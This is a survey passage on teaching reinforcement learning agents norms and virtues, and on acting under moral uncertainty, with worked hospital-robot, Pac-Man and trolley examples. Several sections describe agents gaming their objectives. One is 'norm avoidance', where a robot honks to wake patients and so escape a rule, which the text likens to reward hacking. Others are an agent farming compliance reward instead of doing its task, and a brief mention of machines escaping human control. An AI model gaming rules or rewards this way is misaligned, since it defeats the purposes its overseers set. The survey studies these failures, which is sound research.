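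Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found a problem with rewarding compliance. An agent complies with "if a patient is asleep, be quiet" whenever no patient is asleep, so it collects the reward even when the norm doesn't apply. If the hospital robot earned 2 points for every step on which it broke no norm, it would gain a net 1 point per step and could maximize its score by never delivering the medicine.

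Their example is a merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market, under a norm against cutting wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant gives up the wood only if the reward for compliance exceeds about 103 points per step. But if the reward exceeds about 60, the merchant prefers to stay in a bandit-infested area, collecting it while making hopeless attempts to escape. No reward is therefore large enough to stop the merchant from cutting wood and small enough to keep it from staying with the bandits.

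They therefore reversed the method, so the agent loses points when it breaks a norm and gains nothing for complying. To allow an exception, the designer adds a reward that cancels the penalty. For instance, the merchant loses 100 points for cutting wood but gets 100 back if it has no wood yet. In the test, it cut wood once.

Separate penalties also solve a problem with contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the hospital combines "never enter the ward" and "if you enter, dim your lights" in a single formula. Once the robot enters, the formula is false whatever it does with its lights, so it has no reason to dim them. With two penalties, it can still avoid the second by dimming them. The merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to surrender its goods when attacked there. It avoided the dangerous area it could go around and surrendered its goods in the one it had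 to cross.

The researchers found these penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan made each norm a separate objective and adapted ethical embedding to calculate penalties that enforce a ranking of the norms. They proved that a fully compliant policy, where one exists, minimises the expected number of violations of each norm. The count is discounted, however, so a violation counts for less if the agent delays it.

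The agent also learns separate Q-values for each norm, and a designer can switch a norm off after training by setting its weight to zero. This recovers some of the flexibility of a supervisor. But it works only for norms the agent has already learnt, and the agent may not behave as well as one trained on the new combination of norms from the start.

### Norms for neural networks

Each automaton multiplies the number of states, so ten norms that each need two automaton states would make the Q-table 1,024 times larger. Calculating the penalties also takes a lot of memory, up to 256 gigabytes for two norms in the merchant's small world. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) replaced the table with a DQN or PPO and trained agents with different penalties to find suitable ones. In a new Pac-Man maze, agents without norms ate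 more than 3.6 ghosts per game. Under the vegan norm, the DQN agents ate 0.009 and the PPO agents 0.005.

A harder test combined the vegan norm with a higher-ranking duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. PPO missed the deadline in about 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one the duty requires. DQN missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. Both agents had the same norms and penalties, so the result depended heavily on the learning algorithm.

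For each set of norms, the search tested 100 sets of penalties and trained five agents with each. For the norms that needed the most training, this comes to about 2,500 hours on a single processor core. A hospital that changed its norms might have to repeat the search, so this version loses much of the ease of revision originally promised.

Neufeld and colleagues also relaxed the strict ranking of norms. If avoiding collisions always came first, a self-driving car would never drive, since every trip carries some risk. They allow slightly more violations of an important norm if this greatly reduces violations of a lesser one. That seems sensible for collisions, but it brings back the trade-offs that many people hoped stated norms would replace.

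### Judges that reward a learner

Other researchers combine symbolic reasoning with learning by having a symbolic program judge the actions of a learning program. In 2021, Chaput and colleagues did this in a simulated smart grid, an electricity network whose users decide how much energy to consume, store or trade. Symbolic judges, each covering one moral value, assess the learning agents' actions, and these assessments become the agents' rewards.

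Amounts of energy vary continuously, so a Q-table can't have an entry for each one. The agents therefore use self-organising maps, a kind of neural network in which every unit stores a typical example. For each new reading, the network finds the unit with the closest example and moves that example and those of neighbouring units slightly towards the reading. The units gradually spread out over the situations that occur. One map groups situations and another groups actions. The Q-table has a row for each unit in the first and a column for each unit in the second, so the agent can still use tabular Q-learning.

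AJAR, a framework from 2023, bases the judgements on formal argumentation, in which arguments attack one another and a judge accepts those that survive. In the hospital, "the robot woke a patient" would be an argument against the robot's action. "The medicine was urgent" would defeat that argument, but "the long route was just as quick" would defeat the second argument and restore the first. AJAR judges an action against a chosen moral value, converts the judgement into a number and combines it with the task reward (Alcaraz, 2026, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*).

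A person can read the judge's arguments and see why it objected, but the learner receives only the number. It can't tell whether a small penalty was for a serious wrong with a good excuse or a minor wrong with none. It also has to learn again if the judge's arguments change. These systems therefore make it easier to see what the agent ought to do than why it acts as it does.

### Reputation as a reward

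Many norms are unwritten, such as those on how sharply a driver may accelerate. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) keeps legal and safety norms as explicit rules and learns social norms from data. If the agent chooses an action that breaks a rule, the program substitutes the closest permitted one. The agent may break a social norm, but this lowers its reputation, a number *w* between 0 and 1.

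After each step, the new reputation is the smaller of two numbers:

- *w* + α(e^*w* − 1) + 0.001, which lets the reputation recover gradually;
- δ, which is 1 if the latest action followed all the norms and lower the further it departed from them.

The program multiplies positive task rewards by the new reputation and negative ones by 2 minus that reputation. An agent with a reputation of 0 therefore gets no reward for success, and its negative rewards are doubled. The setting α, which is separate from the learning rate, controls how quickly the reputation recovers. At α = 10, four good steps raise it from 0 to 0.001, then 0.012, then about 0.13, and finally 1.

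A small gridworld shows why this setting matters. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step before that, while a social norm tells it to keep off the lawn. The table gives the discounted return for three routes:

| α | Good steps needed to recover | Worst route across the lawn | Milder route across the lawn | Route round the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
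| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

At α = 10, the agent does best by taking the worst route, because it recovers its reputation just before reaching the goal. It does best by respecting the lawn only when α is 1.2 or below. The effective penalty depends on how soon the reward follows the violation, which has little to do with how wrong the violation was. If the hospital robot woke a patient at the start of a long delivery, it could regain its full reputation before arriving.

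The main experiment used a DQN to drive a car across a simulated junction, where another car had priority. Varys and colleagues trained the social norms on simulated human drivers and compared the full method with versions that used only the rules or only the learnt norms:

| Driver | Time steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 217–225 | Stop for the other car |
| Rules and learnt norms | 225 | Stops for the other car |
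| Rules only | 150 | Accelerates hard to avoid stopping |
| Learnt norms only | 160 | Accelerates normally but doesn't give way |

The rules-only car is good evidence that an agent can obey every written rule and still behave badly. The other comparison is less informative, because the researchers had switched off the simulator's safety rules for the car that used only learnt norms. The full method's results also depended on α. With α at 10 or 0.5, the car crossed too fast, in about 200 steps. It drove like the simulated humans only at 0.1, where a statistical test found no significant difference between its driving and theirs, though this doesn't prove that the two were the same.

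HAVA saves the designer from writing a separate moral reward, but someone still has to adjust α until the behaviour looks right. It also accepts any lawful behaviour that appears in the data, even if it is antisocial. A neural network encodes the social norms, so nobody can read them, and that half of the system loses the main advantage of stating norms.

### The work of writing norms

Even the vegan norm needed extra rules to define when a ghost was within reach and which of Pac-Man's five actions would count as eating it. The game also gave the supervisor the exact position of every ghost, whereas a hospital robot would have to work out from its sensors whether a patient was asleep. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler suggest using image recognition for this, but warn that mistakes would lead to undeserved punishments and missed violations.

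Exceptions may be harder to write than the norms themselves. Alcaraz points out that a designer needs to know what makes a norm irrelevant and what makes it apply again. The hospital might suspend its rule about sleep for urgent medicine, then restore it if a nurse is already bringing the same drug.

Alcaraz addresses this with an algorithm that automatically extracts the arguments behind advisers' decisions. The algorithm is part of a pipeline called π-NoCCHIO, named after Pinocchio, in which advisers correct a learning agent that will do anything for a reward. The advisers represent stakeholders, such as a car's user, its manufacturer and the police. They argue about whether each norm applies in the current situation, a judge decides whether the agent has broken it, and the agent learns from the result. Alcaraz tested this part of the pipeline in simulated taxi worlds, with norms such as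 a ban on speeding.

People can read and correct the extracted arguments, unlike HAVA's network, so this remedy is more promising for a hospital that has to justify its robot's behaviour. But the algorithm can only recover the reasons behind the decisions it receives. If the advisers always excused night nurses for waking patients, it would extract that excuse too, and someone would have to notice and remove it.

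### Norm avoidance

An agent can also follow all the norms and still defeat their purpose. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking. If the hospital forbids the robot to enter the ward while patients are asleep, the robot could spend one step sounding its horn outside the door, then take the short route past patients who are now awake. This would earn it 10 − 3 = 7 points, against 5 for the long route, without breaking the norm.

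The supervisor would not intervene, because it checks only whether a norm applies now. A larger penalty would not help either, because the robot never incurs it. The hospital could add a rule against sounding the horn, but the robot might find another way to wake the patients. Each exception gives the agent another condition it could bring about for its own benefit.

A Pac-Man experiment by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues came close to this. They let the agent eat any ghost once it had broken the vegan norm. In 1,000 games it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the ordinary norm. The researchers suggest that the extra rewards had taught it to get into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. That is plausible, but first offences rose only to 55, from 43 at most, which could be chance. They propose withholding any reward that results from a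 violation. This would help in their game, but not with the robot outside the ward, because that robot commits no violation.

It is also hard to say which cases count as avoidance. A robot that wakes a patient because a doctor asked it to does nothing wrong by then entering the ward. Alcaraz tested ways to prevent norm avoidance, varying whether the agent or something else had made the norm lapse, whether the agent could have reached its goal without the lapse, and whether it had another goal that would have made the norm lapse anyway. These distinctions concern why the agent caused the situation, which a list of permitted actions doesn't record.

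## Training virtues instead of rules or outcomes

Researchers inspired by virtue ethics want the hospital robot to have a disposition like that of a considerate nurse, who would not sound a horn outside the ward to be free to walk through it, even if no rule forbade it. Few people have tried to build such an agent. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes virtue ethics as still relatively elusive computationally.

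### Practice and example

The main argument for training virtues is that people acquire them in much the same way as learning machines acquire skills. Aristotle held that people become brave or fair through habit. He also thought that the young lack practical wisdom, the ability to recognise what a particular situation calls for, because it comes only from experience. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, conclude that a machine has to learn practical wisdom because nobody can program it in advance. They think reinforcement learning suits virtue ethics better than it suits utilitarianism, which also maximises something but has no account of learning.

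An agent can also learn vices by practice, so the reward matters a great deal. Berberich and Diepold acknowledge that it is hard to specify a reward for eudaimonia, Aristotle's term for living well. They suggest three sources: other people's reactions, the machine's reflection on its own past actions, and the example of people with outstanding character. Records of historical exemplars are too few and too dated to train a machine, so they propose collecting demonstrations from the public and applying inverse reinforcement learning. They expect volunteers to behave better than usual because the volunteers know they are being recorded.

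Berberich and Diepold also argue that a virtuous agent has to notice when a situation is a moral one. Taking a bus usually raises no moral question, but if an elderly woman gets on and all the seats are taken, a passenger should offer her one. The decision is easy once the passenger has noticed her. For this reason, they reject adding a separate ethics module to a finished machine.

The paper's boldest claim is that a machine with the virtues of temperance and friendship to humans would not want to improve itself without limit, and so would not escape human control. This may be true, but it assumes that someone can give a machine temperance, and the paper contains no experiment.

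In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) began to express learning from exemplars in formal logic. In a later version of their model, an agent treats someone as an exemplar if that person's actions repeatedly cause a positive emotion in the agent, then generalises from what the person does. Any such method faces the difficulty that if virtues are simply the traits of virtuous people, someone has to know who they are.

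### Courage, generosity and honesty on five islands

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) avoids this circle by defining virtues as the traits that help an agent achieve eudaimonia, which the designer specifies as a goal. The full model has a separate neural network for each virtue. An input network decides which virtue a situation calls for, and that virtue's network chooses the action. Another network then classifies the outcome. The learning system reinforces the virtue that produced the action if the outcome brought the agent closer to its goal, and weakens it otherwise.

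The experiment used a much simpler version, in which each virtue was a single number between −1 and 1. This follows Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. In a simulation called BridgeWorld, 100 agents live on a central island and cross bridges every day to look for food on four others. They have a 10% chance of falling into the water on the way out. Three situations call for a virtue:

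- An agent asks another where the food is. The other tells the truth, if it knows, when its honesty is above 0, and lies when its honesty is below 0.
- An agent that has fallen in calls for help. Another attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds the strength of the current, a random number between −1 and 1.
- A hungry agent begs for food. Another shares its own if its generosity is above 0.

Only courage works as a mean between two extremes here. The chance of a successful rescue falls from 100% in the weakest current to zero in the strongest, and a failed attempt drowns both agents. An attempt is more likely to save a life than to lose an extra one only when the current is below 0, so a courage of about 0 is best for the group. Honesty is effectively either on or off, because an agent with an honesty of 0.1 tells the truth as reliably as one with an honesty of 1.

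Stenseke gave different populations different goals. Selfish agents wanted to keep their food and stay out of the water. Praise-seeking agents wanted others to praise them for honesty, courage and generosity, and not to blame them for the opposite. A third population combined selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a randomly chosen agent that shared their goal and had been more successful at achieving it. The table gives the average death rate in ten runs of 1,000 days, where a rate of 1 means five deaths a day:

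| Goal | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no learning | 2.45 | – |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The population with mixed aims did best but still lost about nine agents a day. The praise-seekers did only slightly better than agents that learnt nothing, partly because praise encouraged reckless rescues and excessive giving. Copying exemplars made the selfish population worse, since its exemplars were the most successfully selfish agents. Stenseke's definition therefore avoids circularity, but whoever chooses the goal has to make the moral judgment.

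Stenseke acknowledges two other limits. Each situation involves only one virtue, so an agent never has to choose between, say, honesty and kindness. The death rate is also a utilitarian measure of virtue.

### A pull towards a disposition

Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, worry that an agent trained only on rewards may really be a consequentialist. They recommend affinity-based reinforcement learning, which pulls the agent's policy towards a chosen pattern of behaviour during training. *Reinforcement Learning Your Way* (2022) had described the method, giving the example of an agent that prefers right turns to left ones. The agent maximises

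J = expected reward − λL

where L measures how far its behaviour is from the pattern:

L = (1/M) × sum over actions of (how often the agent takes the action − how often it should)²

M is the number of actions, and λ sets how strongly the agent is pulled toward the target frequencies. The designer chooses these frequencies, which serve as a role model.

Suppose that the hospital robot's role model takes the long route on 90% of trips. If the robot takes it on a share *p* of its trips, its expected return is 8 − 3*p* and L is (*p* − 0.9)². The best value of *p* is then 0.9 − 1.5/λ, or zero if this is negative:

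| λ | Trips by the long route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 15 | 80% |
| 150 | 89% |

If the reward includes a penalty instead, the robot does best by taking the same route every time, because the penalty applies to each trip separately. The affinity depends on how often the robot takes each route overall, so it can lead the robot to favor one route without always taking it.

A tendency is not always enough for a hospital, because this robot still takes the short route on at least one trip in ten, however strong the pull. Since L measures only overall frequencies, the robot could also meet its target by going round the ward when it is empty and through it when it is full. Vishwanath and colleagues therefore suggest making the target depend on the state, so that an agent could learn to act bravely in some situations and honourably in others.

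### The immigration officer

The same researchers propose role-playing games as a source of moral dilemmas. In *Papers, Please*, the player is an immigration officer who checks people's documents and has to support a family on the pay for correct decisions. Some entrants offer bribes. The moral significance of the player's choices may become clear only after the player has made many of them. The researchers consider this closer to everyday life than a trolley problem.

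Their simplified version has three places (an office, a restaurant and a home) and eight actions, such as admitting an entrant, refusing a bribe or feeding the family. They define honesty by whether the officer refuses bribes, and compassion by whether the officer provides food and heating. The 2022 paper proposes this design but does not train an agent.

*Fog of Love* (Vishwanath and Omlin, 2026) describes a later test of the idea by two of the researchers. They used affinities to guide an agent towards refusing bribes and feeding the family whenever possible, while still saving some of its salary. Chance affected what happened in the environment, and the experiment covered different probabilities of arrest. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) reports that the agent took the virtuous action more often as λ increased, and approached the target frequency when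 λ was large. The hospital robot follows the same pattern. These results show that the method can control how often an agent does something, but the game contained only one moral dilemma and few actions.

### Virtues in a board game

Vishwanath and Omlin then used a harder game, based on the board game *Fog of Love*, in which two players act as characters in a relationship. Each player has secret goals for some of six traits: discipline, curiosity, extraversion, sensitivity, gentleness and sincerity. In each of 100 scenes, both players choose one of three options, which can raise or lower their traits. They also gain or lose satisfaction points depending on whether they choose the same option, and each needs 30 points by the end.

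Each agent receives 44 numbers describing its own goals, both players' current scores, the effects of the three options, and what the players gain or lose by matching. Each agent's neural network turns these into a probability for each option. During training, a second network estimates Q-values from both agents' choices. An agent earns a point when its choice moves a trait towards its goal and loses one when its choice moves a trait away from it.

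A virtue here is a running score, and an agent succeeds when the score reaches its target. If an agent with an affinity for gentleness is short of its target, the program finds an option that would help and moves the agent's probability of choosing it towards 60%, and that of each other option towards 20%. For comparison, some agents had affinities for particular options regardless of what those options did.

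| Affinity of both players | All goals met | Goals met for the favoured trait | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – | 29.7 |
| All three options equally | 57% | – | 34.8 |
| Option 2, whatever it does | 69% | – | 23.7 |
| Discipline | 58% | 99% | 35.4 |
| Gentleness | 63% | 98% | 31.5 |
| Satisfaction | 65% | 95% | −8.0 |

The affinities clearly worked on the traits they targeted. Agents without them met their goals for each trait only about half the time, and their goal for satisfaction 8% of the time. The improvement in overall success is weaker evidence that virtues help. Agents that preferred option 2 met more of their goals than the agents with virtues, because they kept matching each other, which gained them satisfaction. Even a preference for choosing all the options equally produced most of the improvement.

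The agents already received reward for pursuing their trait goals, so the affinities for discipline and gentleness mostly reinforced what they had reason to do anyway. The affinity for satisfaction is a better test of a disposition, because those agents gave up reward to match their partners. It also needed a much stronger pull, with λ at 1,000 instead of 5. The agents did not need to recognize moral situations, since their inputs listed each option's effect on every virtue.

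It is also doubtful that these scores represent virtues. The game assigns the goals at random and they can be negative, so an agent with a goal of −4 for sincerity excels by being insincere. Vishwanath and Omlin appeal to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues belong to particular social practices, as analytic skill belongs to chess. This could explain why a game has its own virtues, but not why insincerity should become one whenever the sincerity goal is negative.

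### The case against rules and single rewards

Ghasemi and Crowley argue that virtue ethics can correct faults in the two usual approaches, which rely on rules or on a single reward. In their view, rules work poorly in ambiguous or changing situations and make an agent comply without giving it lasting habits. They argue that a single reward combines different moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them and encourages the agent to exploit the reward.

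The complaint about rules only partly applies to the normative supervisor that made Pac-Man spare the ghosts, since its norms could include exceptions. But the agent did not develop a habit of sparing ghosts, and would go back to eating them if someone removed the supervisor.

Their own programme starts with social learning, in which agents learn good conduct from imperfect exemplars and refine it through experience. They would combine this with a separate objective for each virtue, limits on harm, and affinities that designers can update as norms change. They also want researchers to draw on more ethical traditions, such as Daoist *wu-wei*, which might become a preference for minimal and reversible actions.

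Ghasemi and Crowley sketch an agent that first filters out actions forbidden by non-negotiable rules. A "router" then chooses between a policy trained for virtue and a utilitarian one, depending on the context. They suggest that the router could learn how to choose by interacting with other agents, with long-term cooperation as its aim.

The paper reports no experiments on any of this programme, and the router looks like the weakest part. Deciding when good character should give way to better results is itself a difficult moral judgement. Training the router on social approval could also go wrong, as it did for the praise-seekers in BridgeWorld.

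### A reward under another name

One objection is that a virtue defined by a number is just an ordinary reward under another name. This clearly applies to the games in which Tennant and colleagues gave an agent 5 points for cooperating and called this kindness. Stenseke's agents also maximise a reward, although it is labelled "eudaimonic" in the formula.

Stenseke replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while the agent's character produces its actions. The same is true of any trained Q-learning agent, which chooses actions from its table of learned values, not from the next reward. A better defence is that Stenseke's agent has a single number for courage, so what it learns from one rescue affects how it behaves in every other, whereas a tabular Q-learner could learn a separate response to each strength of current. The single number makes the agent's conduct consistent, as we would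 expect of a character trait, but that consistency comes from the agent's structure and would remain even if the reward had nothing to do with virtue.

This objection is weaker against affinity-based learning, because its extra term does not reward individual actions and can lead to different behaviour. But the agent still maximises a single number, and λ sets how much reward it will give up for its disposition. Ghasemi and Crowley themselves ask whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to one number, and suggest that if it can't, this may be a structural limit of the method.

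*Virtue and Artificial Moral Intelligence* (2020) objects that an agent must appreciate what numbers refer to, not just the formal relationships between them. Vishwanath and colleagues deny that their immigration officer needs to understand families or food. They are interested in artificial character traits, which they distinguish from human virtues, so the objection is a stronger argument against calling the officer compassionate than against training it to feed the family.

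To tell a disposition from a response to incentives, Ghasemi and Crowley suggest changing the agent's incentives or partners and seeing whether its conduct lasts. If the hospital doubled the penalty for each step and retrained the robot, a 4-point penalty for waking patients would stop working. With an affinity at λ = 15, the robot would still take the long route on 70% of trips, down from 80%. By this test, the affinity is more durable than the penalty for waking patients, although a large enough incentive would still overcome it. Neither the BridgeWorld nor the *Fog of Love* experiments changed the agents' incentives or partners after training.

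## Hedging between rival moral theories

Training virtues, writing norms and setting rewards all require someone to decide first which moral theory is right. Philosophers have not settled this, and an agent that commits fully to one theory will also act on that theory's mistakes. Some researchers therefore have the agent consider several theories and choose a compromise between them.

### Credences and choiceworthiness

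The idea comes from philosophical work on moral uncertainty, uncertainty about what is right that would remain even if a person knew all the relevant facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Jane, who can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She doubts that animal welfare matters morally, but she isn't sure. The risotto is the better choice if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so she should order it.

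A person's credence in a moral theory is the probability they assign to it being correct, and their credences in all the theories add up to 1. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is a number that measures how strongly the theory favours that option.

The simplest policy is to follow the theory with the highest credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject it, partly because its recommendation depends on how finely one divides the theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If they learnt that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gave each 30%, they would follow the rival, even though both versions recommend the same action as before.

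The policy also ignores how much is at stake. In another case, a doctor is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a compromise is slightly wrong on both. The compromise seems sensible, even though the doctor can be certain that it is wrong.

If the theories' scores share a common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each option, the agent multiplies every theory's score by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. Suppose an agent can push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save other people, or do nothing:

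| | Push | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A (credence 0.6) | −1 | 0 |
| Theory B (credence 0.4) | 0 | −4 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| The same, with B's scores multiplied by 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.16 |

The agent pushes the man in the original version but does nothing in the rescaled one, although neither theory's ranking has changed. Nothing in theory B determines which scale is right.

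### Two ways of voting

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) brought this problem into reinforcement learning. In its setting, nobody can tell the agent which moral theory is correct, so the agent has to act on its credence in each. Abel and colleagues' agent, by contrast, was uncertain about a single true utility function and could ask which it was.

An ordinary learning algorithm can maximise expected choiceworthiness if the reward is the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores. Ecoffet and Lehman tried this on a dilemma in which a trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. Their utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. Their deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. With X = 10, diverting the trolley maximises expected choiceworthiness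 if the credence in utilitarianism is above 10%. Changing the deontological score for diverting from −1 to −10 raises that threshold to 53%.

They wanted a theory's influence to depend on its credence, not its scale, a principle they call proportional say. Both of their methods treat each decision as a vote.

In Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory. At every step it casts a positive or negative vote of any size on each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total:

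total for action *a* = sum over theories of (credence × vote for *a*)

Every network has the same voting budget for the whole episode, and each vote uses up an amount equal to its absolute size. If a network overspends, the program shrinks its votes to fit, which leaves no budget for later steps. Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks against each other with PPO, rewarding each one only by its own theory's scores. They aimed for a Nash equilibrium between the networks.

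Variance voting leaves no room for such tactics, because the votes are simply the theory's Q-values on a standard scale:

vote for *a* in state *s* = (Q(*s*, *a*) − μ(*s*)) / σ

Here μ(*s*) is the theory's average Q-value across all actions in that state. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance of the theory's Q-values from μ(*s*), over all actions and all the states the agent visits. The program weights these votes by credence and adds them up as before. MacAskill and colleagues had argued for the same rescaling in single decisions because it gives each theory equal influence. For sequences of decisions, Ecoffet and Lehman gave each theory one network to estimate its Q-values and another to estimate its variance.

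All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and were trained for 10 million steps. X varied from 1 to 10. The credences also varied and were among the networks' inputs, so a designer can change them later without retraining the agent.

### The trolley gridworlds

The classic dilemma, with one person on the side track, tests whether a method takes account of the stakes, and Nash voting did not. The theory with the higher credence determined the choice whether there were two people on the main track or ten, because both networks used their whole voting budget on the only decision they faced. When each episode contained two dilemmas and the size of the second was unknown, the networks saved votes if little was at stake in the first, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to the number of people on the main track.

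Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even in a single dilemma. In a rough estimate that treats the gridworld as one choice, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 84% with two people on the track, or above about 37% with ten.

This sensitivity arises because the variance is averaged over all the values of X. Ten people count for a lot because most of the training dilemmas involved fewer. If X had ranged from 1 to 100, the threshold for ten people would have been about 86%. The designer's choice of training cases therefore affects the moral verdict. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to measure the variance only across the options at hand, which would avoid this problem. But with just two options, each theory would then always cast votes of +1 and −1, and the theory with the higher credence would win regardless of the stakes.

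Ecoffet and Lehman built the double trolley problem to test whether a method can compromise. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favours pushing and deontology favours doing nothing, but diverting the trolley is tolerable to both. The table works through variance voting for X = 10, again as a single choice:

| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
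|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Utilitarian vote | 1.46 | 1.02 | −2.48 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total at equal credences | 0.04 | 0.71 | −0.75 |

In the experiment, variance voting chose to divert the trolley when the credences were fairly close, and did so over a wider range as X increased. Nash voting switched straight from doing nothing to pushing, apart from minor irregularities. The network for the more credible theory had learned enough about its opponent to outvote it completely. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks against randomly chosen opponents, Nash voting sometimes produced a compromise.

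In the guard trolley problem, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. Under utilitarianism the lie doesn't matter, while under deontology it is wrong, but much less so than pushing. Lying and then not pushing is pointless under both theories, yet an agent trained by Q-learning often did this. Q-learning calculates an action's value as if the best next action will follow, so the utilitarian Q-value for lying included the value of then pushing the man. At the next step, deontology outvoted utilitarianism, and the agent did not push. Ecoffet and Lehman call this the illusion of control. They fix it by training each theory's Q-values with SARSA, which uses the action the agent actually takes next. The agent almost never told a pointless lie when trained this way or by Nash voting.

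The doomsday problem adds an irrelevant option to the classic dilemma. The agent can trigger a disaster that utilitarianism scores −300 and deontology −10. It never does so, but the option still changes its behaviour under variance voting, though not under Nash voting. The −300 increases the utilitarian variance so much that the difference between one victim and ten almost disappears after rescaling. In the single-choice version, the credence in utilitarianism needed to save ten people rises from about 37% to 78%, so an agent with equal credences would no longer save them once the disaster option was added.

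A program could delete any option that every theory rejects, but the problem would return if the program gave even a tiny credence to a theory that favoured doomsday.

The plots behind these results come from a single training run for each method and gridworld. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium. Variance voting was more stable, but they constructed a small task in which it can never settle. The variances depend on which states the agent visits, and in that task each choice shifts them in favour of the other. The basic faults are still credible, since most follow from the voting rules.

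### What no voting rule can satisfy

Ecoffet and Lehman trace the trade-off to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections. It concerns three properties:

- no single theory, fixed in advance, always gets its way;
- if every theory prefers one action to another, the agent doesn't choose the worse one (Pareto efficiency);
- adding an option doesn't make the agent switch between the options it already had (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

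No deterministic voting rule can have all three properties. Variance voting is Pareto efficient, so it must sometimes respond to irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting instead fails to be Pareto efficient.

An agent could escape the theorem by choosing which theory to follow by lottery, with each theory's probability equal to its credence. But it would then never compromise between theories. If it held the lottery at every step, it would have a 63% chance of following a theory with 0.1% credence at least once in 1,000 steps, and once might be enough to cause a disaster.

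Duplicate options cause a related problem. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that adding a copy of an existing option can change a theory's variance but doesn't change a scale that runs from the theory's worst option to its best. MacAskill and colleagues reply that each option should have a size, which is divided among the parts if the option is split. Ecoffet and Lehman's formula gives every action equal weight, so when an agent in a corner of their gridworlds has two ways of walking into a wall, both count.

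MacAskill and colleagues aren't very worried about decisions that depend on irrelevant options. In elections, this dependence encourages voters to misstate their preferences, but a moral theory isn't an agent and can't misstate its ranking. Their argument addresses tactical voting, but doesn't explain why the presence of a button that nobody will press should lead to ten people's deaths.

### Who sets the credences?

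Ecoffet and Lehman take the credences as given, from the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected. A designer who builds in a single theory also chooses a credence, 100%, which is harder to defend than an even split. This is a reply to critics who might object that using credences only moves the moral decision from choosing a theory to choosing the percentages.

Using a survey to weight moral theories raises a different difficulty, because the share of people who accept a theory is not the probability that it is true. An agent that uses these shares implements a political compromise, which may be reasonable in a hospital but needs its own justification.

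Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, have stakeholders rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of using credences. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) rank norms in a similar way in *MoralityGym*. A planning program then checks each possible outcome of each action. An outcome is grounds for regret if it violates a theory and another action was foreseeably less likely to do so. The program chooses the action with the lowest probability of regret. For example, a company that makes a beauty product may regret not researching a drug that had an even chance of saving lives. If it does the research and fails, it has nothing to regret, because it knowingly took a good risk.

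Stakeholders may find it easier to agree on a ranking than on percentages, but a ranking can't show that one theory is only slightly more plausible than another. Unlike a Q-learning agent, the planner also needs the probabilities of the outcomes in advance.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, keep the credences but adjust them to the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a stock of insulin or an unconscious patient. The insulin will save more lives only if a military blockade continues, which the robot can't predict well. One of their methods multiplies each credence by a reliability between 0 and 1, set separately for each theory and action, and then rescales the credences to add up to 1. If utilitarianism starts at 60% and its reliability for saving the insulin is 0.1, its credence falls to 13% for that option and stays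 at 60% for saving the patient.

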